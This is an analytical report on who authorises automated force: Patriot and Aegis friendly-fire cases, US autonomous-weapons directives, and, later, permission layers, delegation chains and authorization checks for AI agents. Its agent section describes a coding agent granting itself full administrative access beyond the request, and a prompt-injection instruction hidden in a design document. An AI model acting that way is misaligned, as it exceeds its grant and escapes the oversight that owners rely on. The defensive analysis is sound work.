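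The published catalogue is version 1. Its web references were last checked in January 2021, so it omits later upgrades. The same researchers later built a similar catalogue of loitering munitions, which are drones that circle before they attack. In his 2023 evidence, Watts wrote that open sources give a general idea of how a system could use autonomy, but that outsiders generally can't verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. He urged Britain to publish more and to follow the example of a US presentation at United Nations talks, which explained the human role in a defence against rockets and mortars.

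Official announcements of later engagements don't provide the missing information. After Patriot batteries helped defeat an Iranian missile attack on a base in Qatar, CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) credited the forces' "rapid and coordinated response". That phrase could describe a crew that approved every launch or one that watched the system operate automatically.

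### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot batteries in the invasion of Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they shot down two allied jets because the system and its crews mistook each jet for a missile.

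The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the crew. The descending jet met the stored criteria for such missiles, which were very broad because they drew on types from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

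A friendly reply to the battery's encrypted IFF query would have prevented the mistake. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also had no codes loaded for the unencrypted form of IFF that all the allied aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew had no wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown them a friendly jet.

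The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and both British airmen died. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the whole interval from classification to destruction was three minutes. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

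The board found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*, a US military news story, reports that US investigators agreed. So the crew had permission to fire at an object with that track, although nobody had meant to permit an attack on a British aircraft. The people who wrote the criteria and the rules had left this gap between what was permitted and what was intended, and the crew had little chance to notice it with a minute's warning.

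The public accounts do not establish which mode the battery was in. The board of inquiry wrote that the crew "launched the missile" and considered what would have happened if they had delayed, which suggests that a person had to act. Hawley's account suggests that Patriots were already in automatic mode by then, and the Defense Science Board described the operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". Some of the confusion comes from the board of inquiry's use of the word "autonomously" to describe how the battery was operating when explaining its poor link to headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) changed this to "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily mistake for a firing setting.

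After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. Hawley explains that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Patriot batteries reported an incoming missile, a false track that Hawley attributes to radar interference. The officer directing the engagement at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, he wanted only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the precaution that commanders had added to give people more control meant that his order had the same effect as an order to fire. The first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

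The military's published summary describes the order differently. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as writing that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version. A person authorised that specific shot if the centre ordered a launch, but if it ordered readiness, the authority came from whoever had approved automatic mode earlier.

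People could still have stopped the missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so, but Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command, which oversaw the war, decided against any discipline.

The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles in 30 days, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The board recommended that operators be more involved and have more control. An Army briefing went further and advised crews to run Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

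Giving operators more control would probably have helped the Hornet's pilot, since the officer at headquarters apparently didn't intend to fire. It might have helped the Tornado less, because the crew that fired on it had a decision to make and trusted the computer. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an assessment for the Army's research laboratory, Hawley (2007) found that tests had already revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify objects, but the warnings had not been included in operators' training. He argued that a crew that accepts the system's recommendation uncritically is not supervising it effectively.

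That kind of supervision is hard to maintain. The general who requested Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Years later, DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, an article from a US defence information centre, criticised the Army for still judging the readiness of Patriot units only by the state of their equipment.

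### When people gave the order

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on their captain's order as it climbed out of an Iranian airport, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser's Aegis combat system could not determine the aircraft's type, so the crew had to judge that themselves, and they took it for an Iranian fighter diving towards the ship. Bode and Watts recount that the display showed the plane climbing, and that Aegis had automatically changed its track number and given the old one to a US Navy jet that was coming in to land, without the captain knowing.

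He had about four minutes from the plane's first appearance on radar, longer than the Tornado's attackers had. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the US had loosened its rules of engagement after two missiles from an Iraqi jet hit an American frigate the year before, killing 37 sailors. The captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data and decided that the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane.

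The crew of a similar cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, made a comparable mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. They took a returning American F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down, though both aviators ejected safely. The cruiser also fired at a second jet, and the missile missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that investigators blamed causes including poor joint training and the failure of others on the cruiser to challenge the mistake forcefully. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes a voice on the radio calling, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered a ceasefire but did not do so for almost five minutes after the first report of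 the engagement.

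## How rules define limited defensive use

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has an exemption for weapons like Phalanx and Patriot, which may have to stop an attack before anyone can approve each shot. The directive determines whose approval the armed forces need before they develop an autonomous weapon and put it into service. Crews get their permission to fire from commanders' orders and the rules of engagement, not from the directive. Commanders must use the weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval.

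The directive applies to non-lethal force, so it covers jammers as well as guns. It excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons, so a program that breaks into enemy computers on its own is outside these rules.

### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

Under the definition that made the Altius hard to classify, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions.

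This definition depends on the weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it while its operator is asleep. The directive also doesn't specify how much damage is unacceptable. If a gun's first burst can bring down an airliner, an operator who can only prevent the second burst arguably can't supervise the gun as the definition requires.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets, alert the operator, rank the chosen targets, time the shot and guide the weapon in its final approach. A missile that locks on after launch can also count if the crew's procedures maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

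Because one definition depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what people intend, a drone like the Altius can seem to fit both. Under the approval rules, the drone does not qualify as purely semi-autonomous if the Army intends to use an autonomous operating mode, even as a backup. If the drone has such a mode but nobody intends to use it, the directive's flow chart appears to exempt it from senior review.

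A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks. A general class of target, such as one model of tank, doesn't count. Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore not semi-autonomous, because its crew has chosen a class of object, anything with a certain speed and path, and the gun selects the individual targets.

Even a particular formation can be hard to define. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the software decides which tanks the officer meant, and it could easily include one from another unit.

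### The conditions of the exemption

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (being made available for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research for the development decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the fielding decision.

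The main defensive exemption removes this senior review for operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets. The weapons must be used for local defence, to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks on installations with personnel or on platforms with people aboard. A weapon must meet all of these conditions. For example, a battery that operators could switch on but not stop would need the review even if it only ever fired at incoming missiles.

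Materiel targets are objects, but people may be inside them. The British Tornado that a Patriot missile system shot down in 2003 was a materiel target with two airmen aboard. Under this condition, an exempt gun could not select soldiers climbing a base's fence as targets, but it could fire at an aircraft attacking the base, even with a pilot aboard.

The directive does not define "local" or give a distance at which defence stops being local. A gun that reaches 1,500 metres from its ship is local on any reading. It is unclear whether a missile that hits an aircraft 100 kilometres away also counts when it is protecting a base. The word does seem to exclude a weapon that flies out to look for targets, as the Harpy does. Staff who relied only on the flow chart could miss this condition, because its summary of the exemption leaves out the word "local".

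The directive does not define "time-critical" or "saturation" either. In ordinary use, an attack is time-critical if it leaves too little time for a normal decision, and a saturation attack if there are too many attackers to handle one by one. Suppose a base detects a drone 4 kilometres away, flying towards it at 40 metres per second. An officer has 100 seconds to approve a shot, which may well be enough. If 50 drones arrive together, she has 2 seconds for each, so the exemption can cover a drone in a swarm but not the same type of drone alone.

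The weapon must also intercept the attack. A missile fired at an enemy launcher before an attack has begun might save the same lives, but it does not intercept an attempted attack.

The exemption applies only where there are personnel to protect, so an autonomous gun guarding an empty ammunition depot would need senior review, while the same gun at a staffed barracks might not. Commanders must make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption without specific approval. An officer who moved the barracks gun to a border crossing to stop vehicles would therefore need that approval.

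Separate exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, the defence of uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets. The last exemption could cover a jammer that chooses which drones to jam, even if no operator supervises it.

### What the exemption leaves in place

An exempt weapon does not need the additional review by senior officials, but it must still go through rigorous testing of its hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The service that buys it must have lawyers review whether it complies with the law, particularly the law of war, and must certify that operators have had the right training.

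It also does not remove the directive's central requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances. For a gun that must react within seconds, human judgment may consist mostly of deciding when to switch it to automatic and where it may fire.

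An exempt weapon does not get a second review from people outside its own programme. In a senior review, the three officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to anything that is not a target. That check might have caught Patriot's overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, but only if the officials had read the test results and insisted on changes.

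A weapon that does not qualify for the exemption can still be legal. Three officials could approve an autonomous weapon for offensive use, and the directive does not require them to announce it. Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but this describes what has happened under the procedure so far rather than what the procedure allows. Just Security also knows of no reports that the US has deployed such a weapon, though this is only weak evidence because approvals could be secret.

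### How the defensive category grew

The previous version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), already exempted supervised defences against time-critical and saturation attacks. The table compares its main clauses with those of the 2023 version.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of exempt defences | Anything except humans | Materiel targets |
| Defending bases | Static defence of manned installations | Static defence of installations with personnel, including by a networked weapon located elsewhere |
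| Defending crewed platforms | Onboard defence | Onboard defence, networked defence or both |
| Defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if the weapon is operator-supervised and engages materiel targets, and the vehicle or vessel is operationally deployed |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Must not select and engage new targets | No separate rule |
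| "Specific target group" | Term used without a definition | Defined |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Changes to an approved weapon | Further testing | Further testing, and a new senior review if the weapon falls outside its approval |
| Record of reliance on an exemption | No requirement | Required through acquisition guidance |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

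The networked clauses let an exempt weapon protect a place other than its own location. A launcher several kilometres down the coast can defend a base, and one ship can defend another. This is useful because the distant launcher may have the better shot. But its crew may know less about which aircraft the base is expecting, and the 2003 Patriot losses show what can happen when a crew's picture of the airspace is incomplete. The directive still requires the defence to be local, but does not define "local" for cases where the weapon and what it protects are in different places.

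The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is a larger change. It does not require the defence to be local, or the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. For example, an armed drone boat might be on patrol 300 kilometres from the nearest friendly ship when a fishing boat approaches slowly and the drone boat's software classifies it as a threat. If the weapon is operator-supervised, this exemption could cover firing at the fishing boat to protect the drone boat, even though there might be ten minutes to ask someone, no one is aboard the drone boat, and several people may be on the fishing boat.

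The law of war and the rules of engagement would still apply, and they might forbid the shot. The exemption also requires supervision, and an operator can only stop a distant weapon through a communications link, so designers who want the exemption have to plan for an enemy jamming that link. The armed forces have reasons to defend uncrewed vessels, which can be expensive and carry sensitive equipment, but those reasons do not explain why a weapon that has time to wait for approval should be exempt from senior review.

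In 2012, the department also required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone would not pick new targets by itself after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence. A drone designed to start choosing targets when the link fails would have an autonomous mode, so it would need the senior review unless another exemption applied. Senior officials could also have approved such a drone under the 2012 rules, so the change is smaller than it first appears. But the older sentence was easier for an engineer to follow because it described exactly what the weapon must not do.

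The 2023 text also changed the definition of target selection from the determination that a target "is to be engaged", as the 2012 text had it, to the identification of a target for engagement. Suppose software marks a truck as an enemy launcher and an officer orders the strike. The officer clearly selected the truck under the 2012 definition, but somebody could argue that the software selected it under the 2023 one, although the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly lets software identify potential targets.

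At least one change made the rules stricter. Designers must now keep engagements within an intended area as well as an intended time, and a weapon that can't do that must stop or get input from an operator. The waiver clause no longer excludes legal reviews, but the services' duty to conduct them is in a different part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover. An urgent waiver could therefore remove the senior officials' check that a legal review had taken place, but not the review itself.

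The 2023 exemption is broader in practice than the 2012 one when scope is defined as a set of permitted combinations. It keeps nearly all the defensive uses exempted in 2012 and adds networked defence and the protection of uncrewed vehicles. Anyone who describes a weapon as "exempt under the US defensive rules" should therefore give the year of the rules.

### Changes that need a new approval

Once the senior officials have approved an autonomous weapon, later versions can rely on that approval only if they stay within its scope. The 2023 directive lists five kinds of change that can take a modified version outside it. Suppose the officials have approved a drone that hunts for enemy radars in a desert:

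- **Algorithms:** engineers replace software that recognises radio signals with software that recognises radars in camera images.
- **Missions:** commanders want the drone to patrol captured territory for days instead of clearing a route before an air raid.
- **Environments:** the drone will fly over a city.
- **Targets:** it will also attack the trucks that supply the radars.
- **Countermeasures:** the enemy is expected to put decoy transmitters on the roofs of apartment blocks.

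The modified drone needs a new review before formal development and another before fielding if it differs substantially enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially", so whether the drone needs these reviews depends on how precisely the officials described what they approved. If they described it only as "a radar-hunting drone", almost nothing would count as a change of environment.

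The clause also applies to modified versions, but it is unclear whether the old approval lapses if the enemy introduces decoys and the drone itself is unchanged. Another part of the directive requires the services to monitor for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more testing, but this is not the same as asking the officials for approval again.

The five factors do not include the human role or the number of weapons that one operator supervises. If a new version no longer alerts its operator before an attack, the change might count as a change to the algorithms, or the system's owner might describe it as a new display setting. The number of weapons per operator can rise from two to twenty without any change to an individual drone.

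An exempt weapon does not need senior approval, so there are no approved terms for a later change to breach. Its owners need only check that its intended use still fits the exemption. If engineers gave a ship's gun entirely new software for classifying missiles, the gun would need more testing but no senior review, provided it still defended a crewed ship in the permitted way. This is a weakness in the exemption, because the new software could misclassify airliners that the old software had recognised.

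The 2023 directive addresses part of this problem by requiring documentation. The under secretary for acquisition must make sure that the department's guidance requires programmes to document any decision that a weapon is exempt. Programmes should do this before formal development and again before fielding, whichever acquisition route they take. The directive doesn't specify what the document should contain or require anyone to publish it. Recording the expected attacks, the time available to operators and the software version would let a later commander see whether the decision still made sense, which would be difficult if the document only named the exemption.

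### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version in early December, and missing the deadline does not cancel it.

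The memorandum contains no new wording for the defensive exemption. It requires the update to respect the chain of command and to fit a wider policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That is less demanding than operator supervision, which requires that people be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the update replaced operator supervision with controllability, a weapon might qualify for the exemption even though its operators could correct it only after it had hit the wrong aircraft.

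An annual review would help keep the directive up to date but would also make it more important to record which edition applied to a decision. The 2012 directive, as originally signed, was due to expire after ten years unless the department renewed it, while the 2023 text has no expiry date.

CSIS argues for defining an autonomous weapon more broadly, to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile. This would suit networked defence better than the current approach, because if one program assigns targets to guns on six ships, separate reviews of the guns could miss a fault in the program. But a broader definition could also cover software that only suggests targets to officers, so the department would need to distinguish programs that make decisions from those that only provide information. Just Security raises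 a similar question about AI agents that plan actions for commanders, and calls for the update to specify how they should be classified.

Congress could also write its own rules. A Senate panel had approved some by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

### The counter-drone memoranda

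In the autumn of 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued two versions of a memorandum on defending US bases and other sites against drones. They change how quickly the armed forces can obtain counter-drone weapons, but apparently not who may fire them or whether a weapon may fire by itself.

In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reports that the first version, dated 28 September, requires officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone requests as operational risks. It also orders a single process for granting an "authority to operate" within days or weeks instead of months. In the department's usage, an authority to operate is permission to run a system on its networks after a security assessment, so a counter-drone gun can have one without having permission to fire.

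The department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the memorandum does not change the policies or procedures that govern operational use, including those under the statute on protecting certain military sites from drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports the same limit but attributes it to the department, so it isn't independent confirmation.

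The memorandum could still affect how carefully people check autonomous weapons. A supervised gun that protects a staffed base from drone swarms would probably be exempt from senior review, leaving testing, safety and legal reviews as the main checks before fielding. Under the memorandum, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can grant temporary approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable.

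Reusing a good safety review saves time and need not make anyone less safe, but it is hard to decide what counts as the same use. A gun that passed its review at a remote desert base might be dangerous at a base beside a city airport, even if both bases want to stop the same model of drone. Officials who refuse a request must send a signed explanation to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. This discourages careless refusals, but it may also encourage officials to approve requests they have doubts about.

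Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the "corrected copy" of 5 November sends completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, instead of through a deputy general counsel named in the earlier version. The correction also removed a sentence that gave this deputy a role in coordinating reviews before fielding. None of the reported changes gives a crew or a weapon new permission to fire.

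The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet about a December 2025 memorandum, describes "empowering commanders to unambiguously apply their authority" against threatening drones, and gives commanders on the ground discretion to defend the airspace. Commanders could still require an operator to approve every shot, so the fact sheet does not establish that any machine may choose its own targets.

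### Drawing the line by target and surroundings

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has urged governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons, where, for how long and at what scale they operate, and the situations in which people use them. For example, governments might allow them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Operators would also need to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

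The US exemption and the ICRC's proposal both favour supervised weapons that fire at objects. An autonomous weapon that targets people needs approval from senior officials under the US directive, whereas the ICRC would ban it.

The US and ICRC conditions also treat the surroundings differently. A Phalanx gun on a ship in the open ocean would fit both sets of conditions fairly well. Near a busy airport, it could keep its US exemption, because the exemption depends on the attack and on what the gun protects. Under the ICRC's example of a limit, the civilian aircraft nearby could be a reason not to use the gun in automatic mode at all. That limit would address a real danger to civilian aircraft, but a strict version could leave a base beside a city without automatic protection from a missile attack. Governments could instead set tighter limits on where the gun can fire and how long it stays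 in automatic mode when civilians are nearby.

Countries have found it hard to agree on what these rules should cover. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade at the United Nations forum for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. In 2023, the UN set a goal of a binding agreement by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. A July 2026 Just Security article attributed the lack of success partly to disagreement over definitions. A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" would cover Phalanx if it used the American definition of autonomy and made no exception for defence, but might not if "fully" meant that no operator could intervene.

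## How authority is granted to general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent gets its permissions from several companies and people who may never have spoken to each other, whereas a gun crew's permission to fire comes down one chain of command. Suppose an online shop's checkout stops working, and the engineer on call opens a coding agent, types "get checkout working again" and starts phoning colleagues. The agent's permissions depend partly on rules its developer wrote months ago and settings the shop's administrators chose, and the engineer may not know either.

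### The layers of one request

| Layer | Who sets it | Example for the checkout repair |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's usage rules | The company that makes the agent | Never send passwords to an outside website |
| Organisation's instructions | The shop's administrators and team leaders | Ask before changing the database |
| Credentials | Whoever created the account that the agent uses | An administrator login for all the shop's servers |
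| Request | The engineer | "Get checkout working again" |
| Approval prompts | The engineer, while the agent works | Yes to restarting a server |
| Sub-agents | The first agent, if it may delegate | A second agent reads the error logs |

The developer can forbid the agent to publish passwords, but it can't authorise anyone to change the shop's servers. The engineer can't authorise what she has no right to do herself. If only the finance team may switch off the fraud check, her request doesn't cover it. The agent therefore has authority for an action only if the developer, the organisation and the request all allow it. If D, O and R are the sets of actions that each of them allows, then

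authority = D ∩ O ∩ R,

and some of those actions also need the engineer's approval at the time.

The formula leaves out the credentials because a login is a capability. It determines which commands the servers will accept, and the shop may have created it for different work. An administrator login lets the agent delete every order the shop has taken, even though nobody involved in the repair wants that.

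Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from the company's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. A user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The role included the access the user wanted but also granted far more than they had requested. An automated check blocked the change.

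R is the hardest set to write down because "get checkout working again", like the earlier "fix the problem", leaves the agent to decide how. The engineer would probably be glad if the agent restarted a server and horrified if it switched off a fraud check that was rejecting good orders. She may not have thought of that possibility at two in the morning.

Another common mistake is to assume that changing one layer changes the others. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on coding agents, compares Claude Code's behaviour under written instructions to ask before certain changes, under instructions to proceed autonomously on routine edits, and with no instructions. The comparison leaves out the product's built-in permission prompts because they appeared regardless of the instructions. A team leader's instruction to "proceed autonomously" therefore leaves the prompts on. An instruction to ask before changing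 the database also still applies after an engineer switches the prompts off.

Sometimes one layer overrides another. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Users can also write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, auto mode suspends any of these rules that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and restores them when the user switches to another mode.

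### Least privilege and expiry

The oldest remedy for logins that grant too much access is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The checkout agent might be allowed to read logs, restart the checkout server and undo the server's last update, but not to access customer records.

This works well when someone understands the task in advance, but the engineer doesn't yet know what broke. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that nobody can list every action an agent might need, because agents devise new ones as they work. They prefer to limit the resources an agent can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. Such limits are easier to write but coarse. An agent that may edit the checkout's configuration to correct a typing error can also disable the fraud check there.

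Time limits deal with permissions that people forget to remove. The engineer might give the agent access for one hour, after which the servers refuse its commands. Many proposals for agents build on OAuth, a standard that lets someone give one program access to an account in another without sharing a password. The program receives a token that lists what it may do and for how long. Ibrahim and Li object that the token's contents don't change after it is issued. If the security team discovers an intruder 20 minutes into the repair, the token still lists the same permissions.

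### Delegation chains

The checkout agent may start a second agent to read logs and a third to change code. A common safeguard is to let each agent pass on no more than it received. If S₀ is the engineer's own scope, S₁ the first agent's and S₂ the log reader's, then

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂.

Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation. They can also limit the length of the chain. A limit of zero forbids the first agent to delegate, and a limit of one lets it delegate to an agent that can't delegate further. However, narrowing each link doesn't cap total spending, as in the example of the agent that shared its $500 allowance with ten others.

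Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, have formalised part of this. Their system stores people, agents, delegations and resources as a graph and consults it whenever an agent tries to use something. They prove that, if the company's rules meet certain conditions, an agent can get access to a resource only when

- some person has that access,
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and
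- the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the resource belongs.

They also prove that adding agents in this way never changes what people can access. If a delegation expires or someone ends the session, the agent fails its next check unless it has another valid chain of delegation.

The paper's main example is a team of coding agents. A user, Alice, delegates to a planning agent, which delegates reading to one agent and code changes to another. A design document contains a hidden instruction to push the code to production, an attack known as prompt injection. The reading agent may follow the instruction, but the attempt fails because that agent has no permission to touch the code. This protection depends on every action passing through the permission check, which an agent with a spare password could bypass.

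The proof shows that each chain starts with someone who has access, but not that every link is narrower than the one before. Ibrahim and Li leave the rules for comparing scopes to whoever designs the policy, and list a formal treatment of narrowing as future work. Their condition also requires only one person with access, so if Alice and Bob both delegate to the same agent, the agent could, while working for Alice, pass the check for a file that only Bob may read. A company could avoid this by giving each user a separate agent identity.

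They tested speed by generating artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack and measuring how long the checks took. The largest set, modelled on Google Drive, had 1,000 people, 500 agents and about 786,000 stored relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every set, which is fast enough to check every action, although the average check in the largest set took 2.2 times as long as it did without agents. No AI agent took part in these tests, so they don't show how often the rules would block useful work or whether a company could keep the graph accurate. The coding team is an illustration, and the wider architecture is a proposed design.

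Access checks also can't catch an instruction that is permitted but mistaken. Suppose the engineer's request reaches the second agent as "stop the checkout errors" and the third as "stop the error messages", and the third agent turns off error reporting. Each agent received a narrower task and stayed within its permissions, but customers still can't pay.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind explain such failures with a term from the study of organisations. A subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of orders they carry out without thinking critically about them. For current AI systems, it covers almost any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass unquestioned down a long chain of delegation. They want agents to recognise when a harmless-looking request is ambiguous enough to query, and they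 call for stricter control of tasks that people can't undo or whose results are hard to verify.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework that defines delegation and lists features for describing delegated tasks. It is not evidence that agents can tell when to ask a person, and an agent that asked about everything would be useless overnight, when no one is available to answer. The framework defines delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority. But software can't owe the duties that a human agent does, so a person or company has to remain accountable however long the chain of delegation becomes.

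### Permission that changes while the agent works

A grant can be sensible when someone makes it and unjustified an hour later. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* addresses this by separating the most that an agent may ever do from what it may do now. The owner sets a ceiling. The system then works out the agent's current authority from evidence that it is safe to let the agent act. In the paper's notation, simplified,

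A_eff(t) ⪯ A,

where A is the ceiling, A_eff(t) is the authority at time t, and ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect". This is a partial order, like the one for scope sets.

Evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to present conditions. In the paper's example, an owner tests a share-trading agent in calm markets. When prices begin to swing violently, the test results are still valid but no longer apply. The system might lower the agent's trading limits or require a person to approve each order, even though the agent hasn't changed. New evidence can restore the agent's freedom, up to the ceiling.

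An agent's authority can change while its work waits in a queue, so the system increases a version number with each change. An order approved under version 41 may still be waiting when version 42 cuts the trading limit. The software that guards the broker then rejects the order, and the agent needs a new authorisation. A system that checked only at the moment of approval would have let the order through. The checkout agent has the same problem if it schedules a database repair for four o'clock and the engineer ends its access at three.

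The tests ran prepared scenarios against a simulated broker, and a local gateway rejected the outdated orders. They are evidence that the mechanism works in one program for one kind of task. The paper only proposes using it in other fields, and acknowledges that writing a requirement into the system doesn't protect anyone if software can't observe or enforce it. "Don't annoy loyal customers" would be such a requirement for the shop.

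### How organisations describe their own grants

Few organisations seem to work with anything this precise. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, from fields including telecommunications, defence, banking and government. They found that within a single organisation, AI's authority varied by task and stage of work. At one company that modernises old software, agents had considerable freedom in working out how existing systems functioned, while people kept control of major design decisions. An educational technology company let AI write and review code but reserved the overall architecture for people. In a carmaker's driver-assistance work, AI had the least authority over the whole system's design and growing authority over small modules.

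Bosch and colleagues place authority on a five-level scale, from help with local tasks to work across several organisations. They expect different parts of one organisation to fit different levels, so a statement such as "the company lets AI agents write its software" could be true of one team but not another. None of the interviewees put their organisation at the top level.

The main hypothesis of the study by Bosch and colleagues is that authority should match an organisation's ability to test, contain and supervise its agents. Too much authority creates "pathological risk", and too little creates "unnecessary friction". In one interviewee's example of the risk, engineers gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its tests, and it went off course before a fail-safe stopped it. At the other extreme, a bank required a person to be involved in every use of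 AI. Its interviewee acknowledged that this slowed things down, but described it as a deliberate trade for lower risk.

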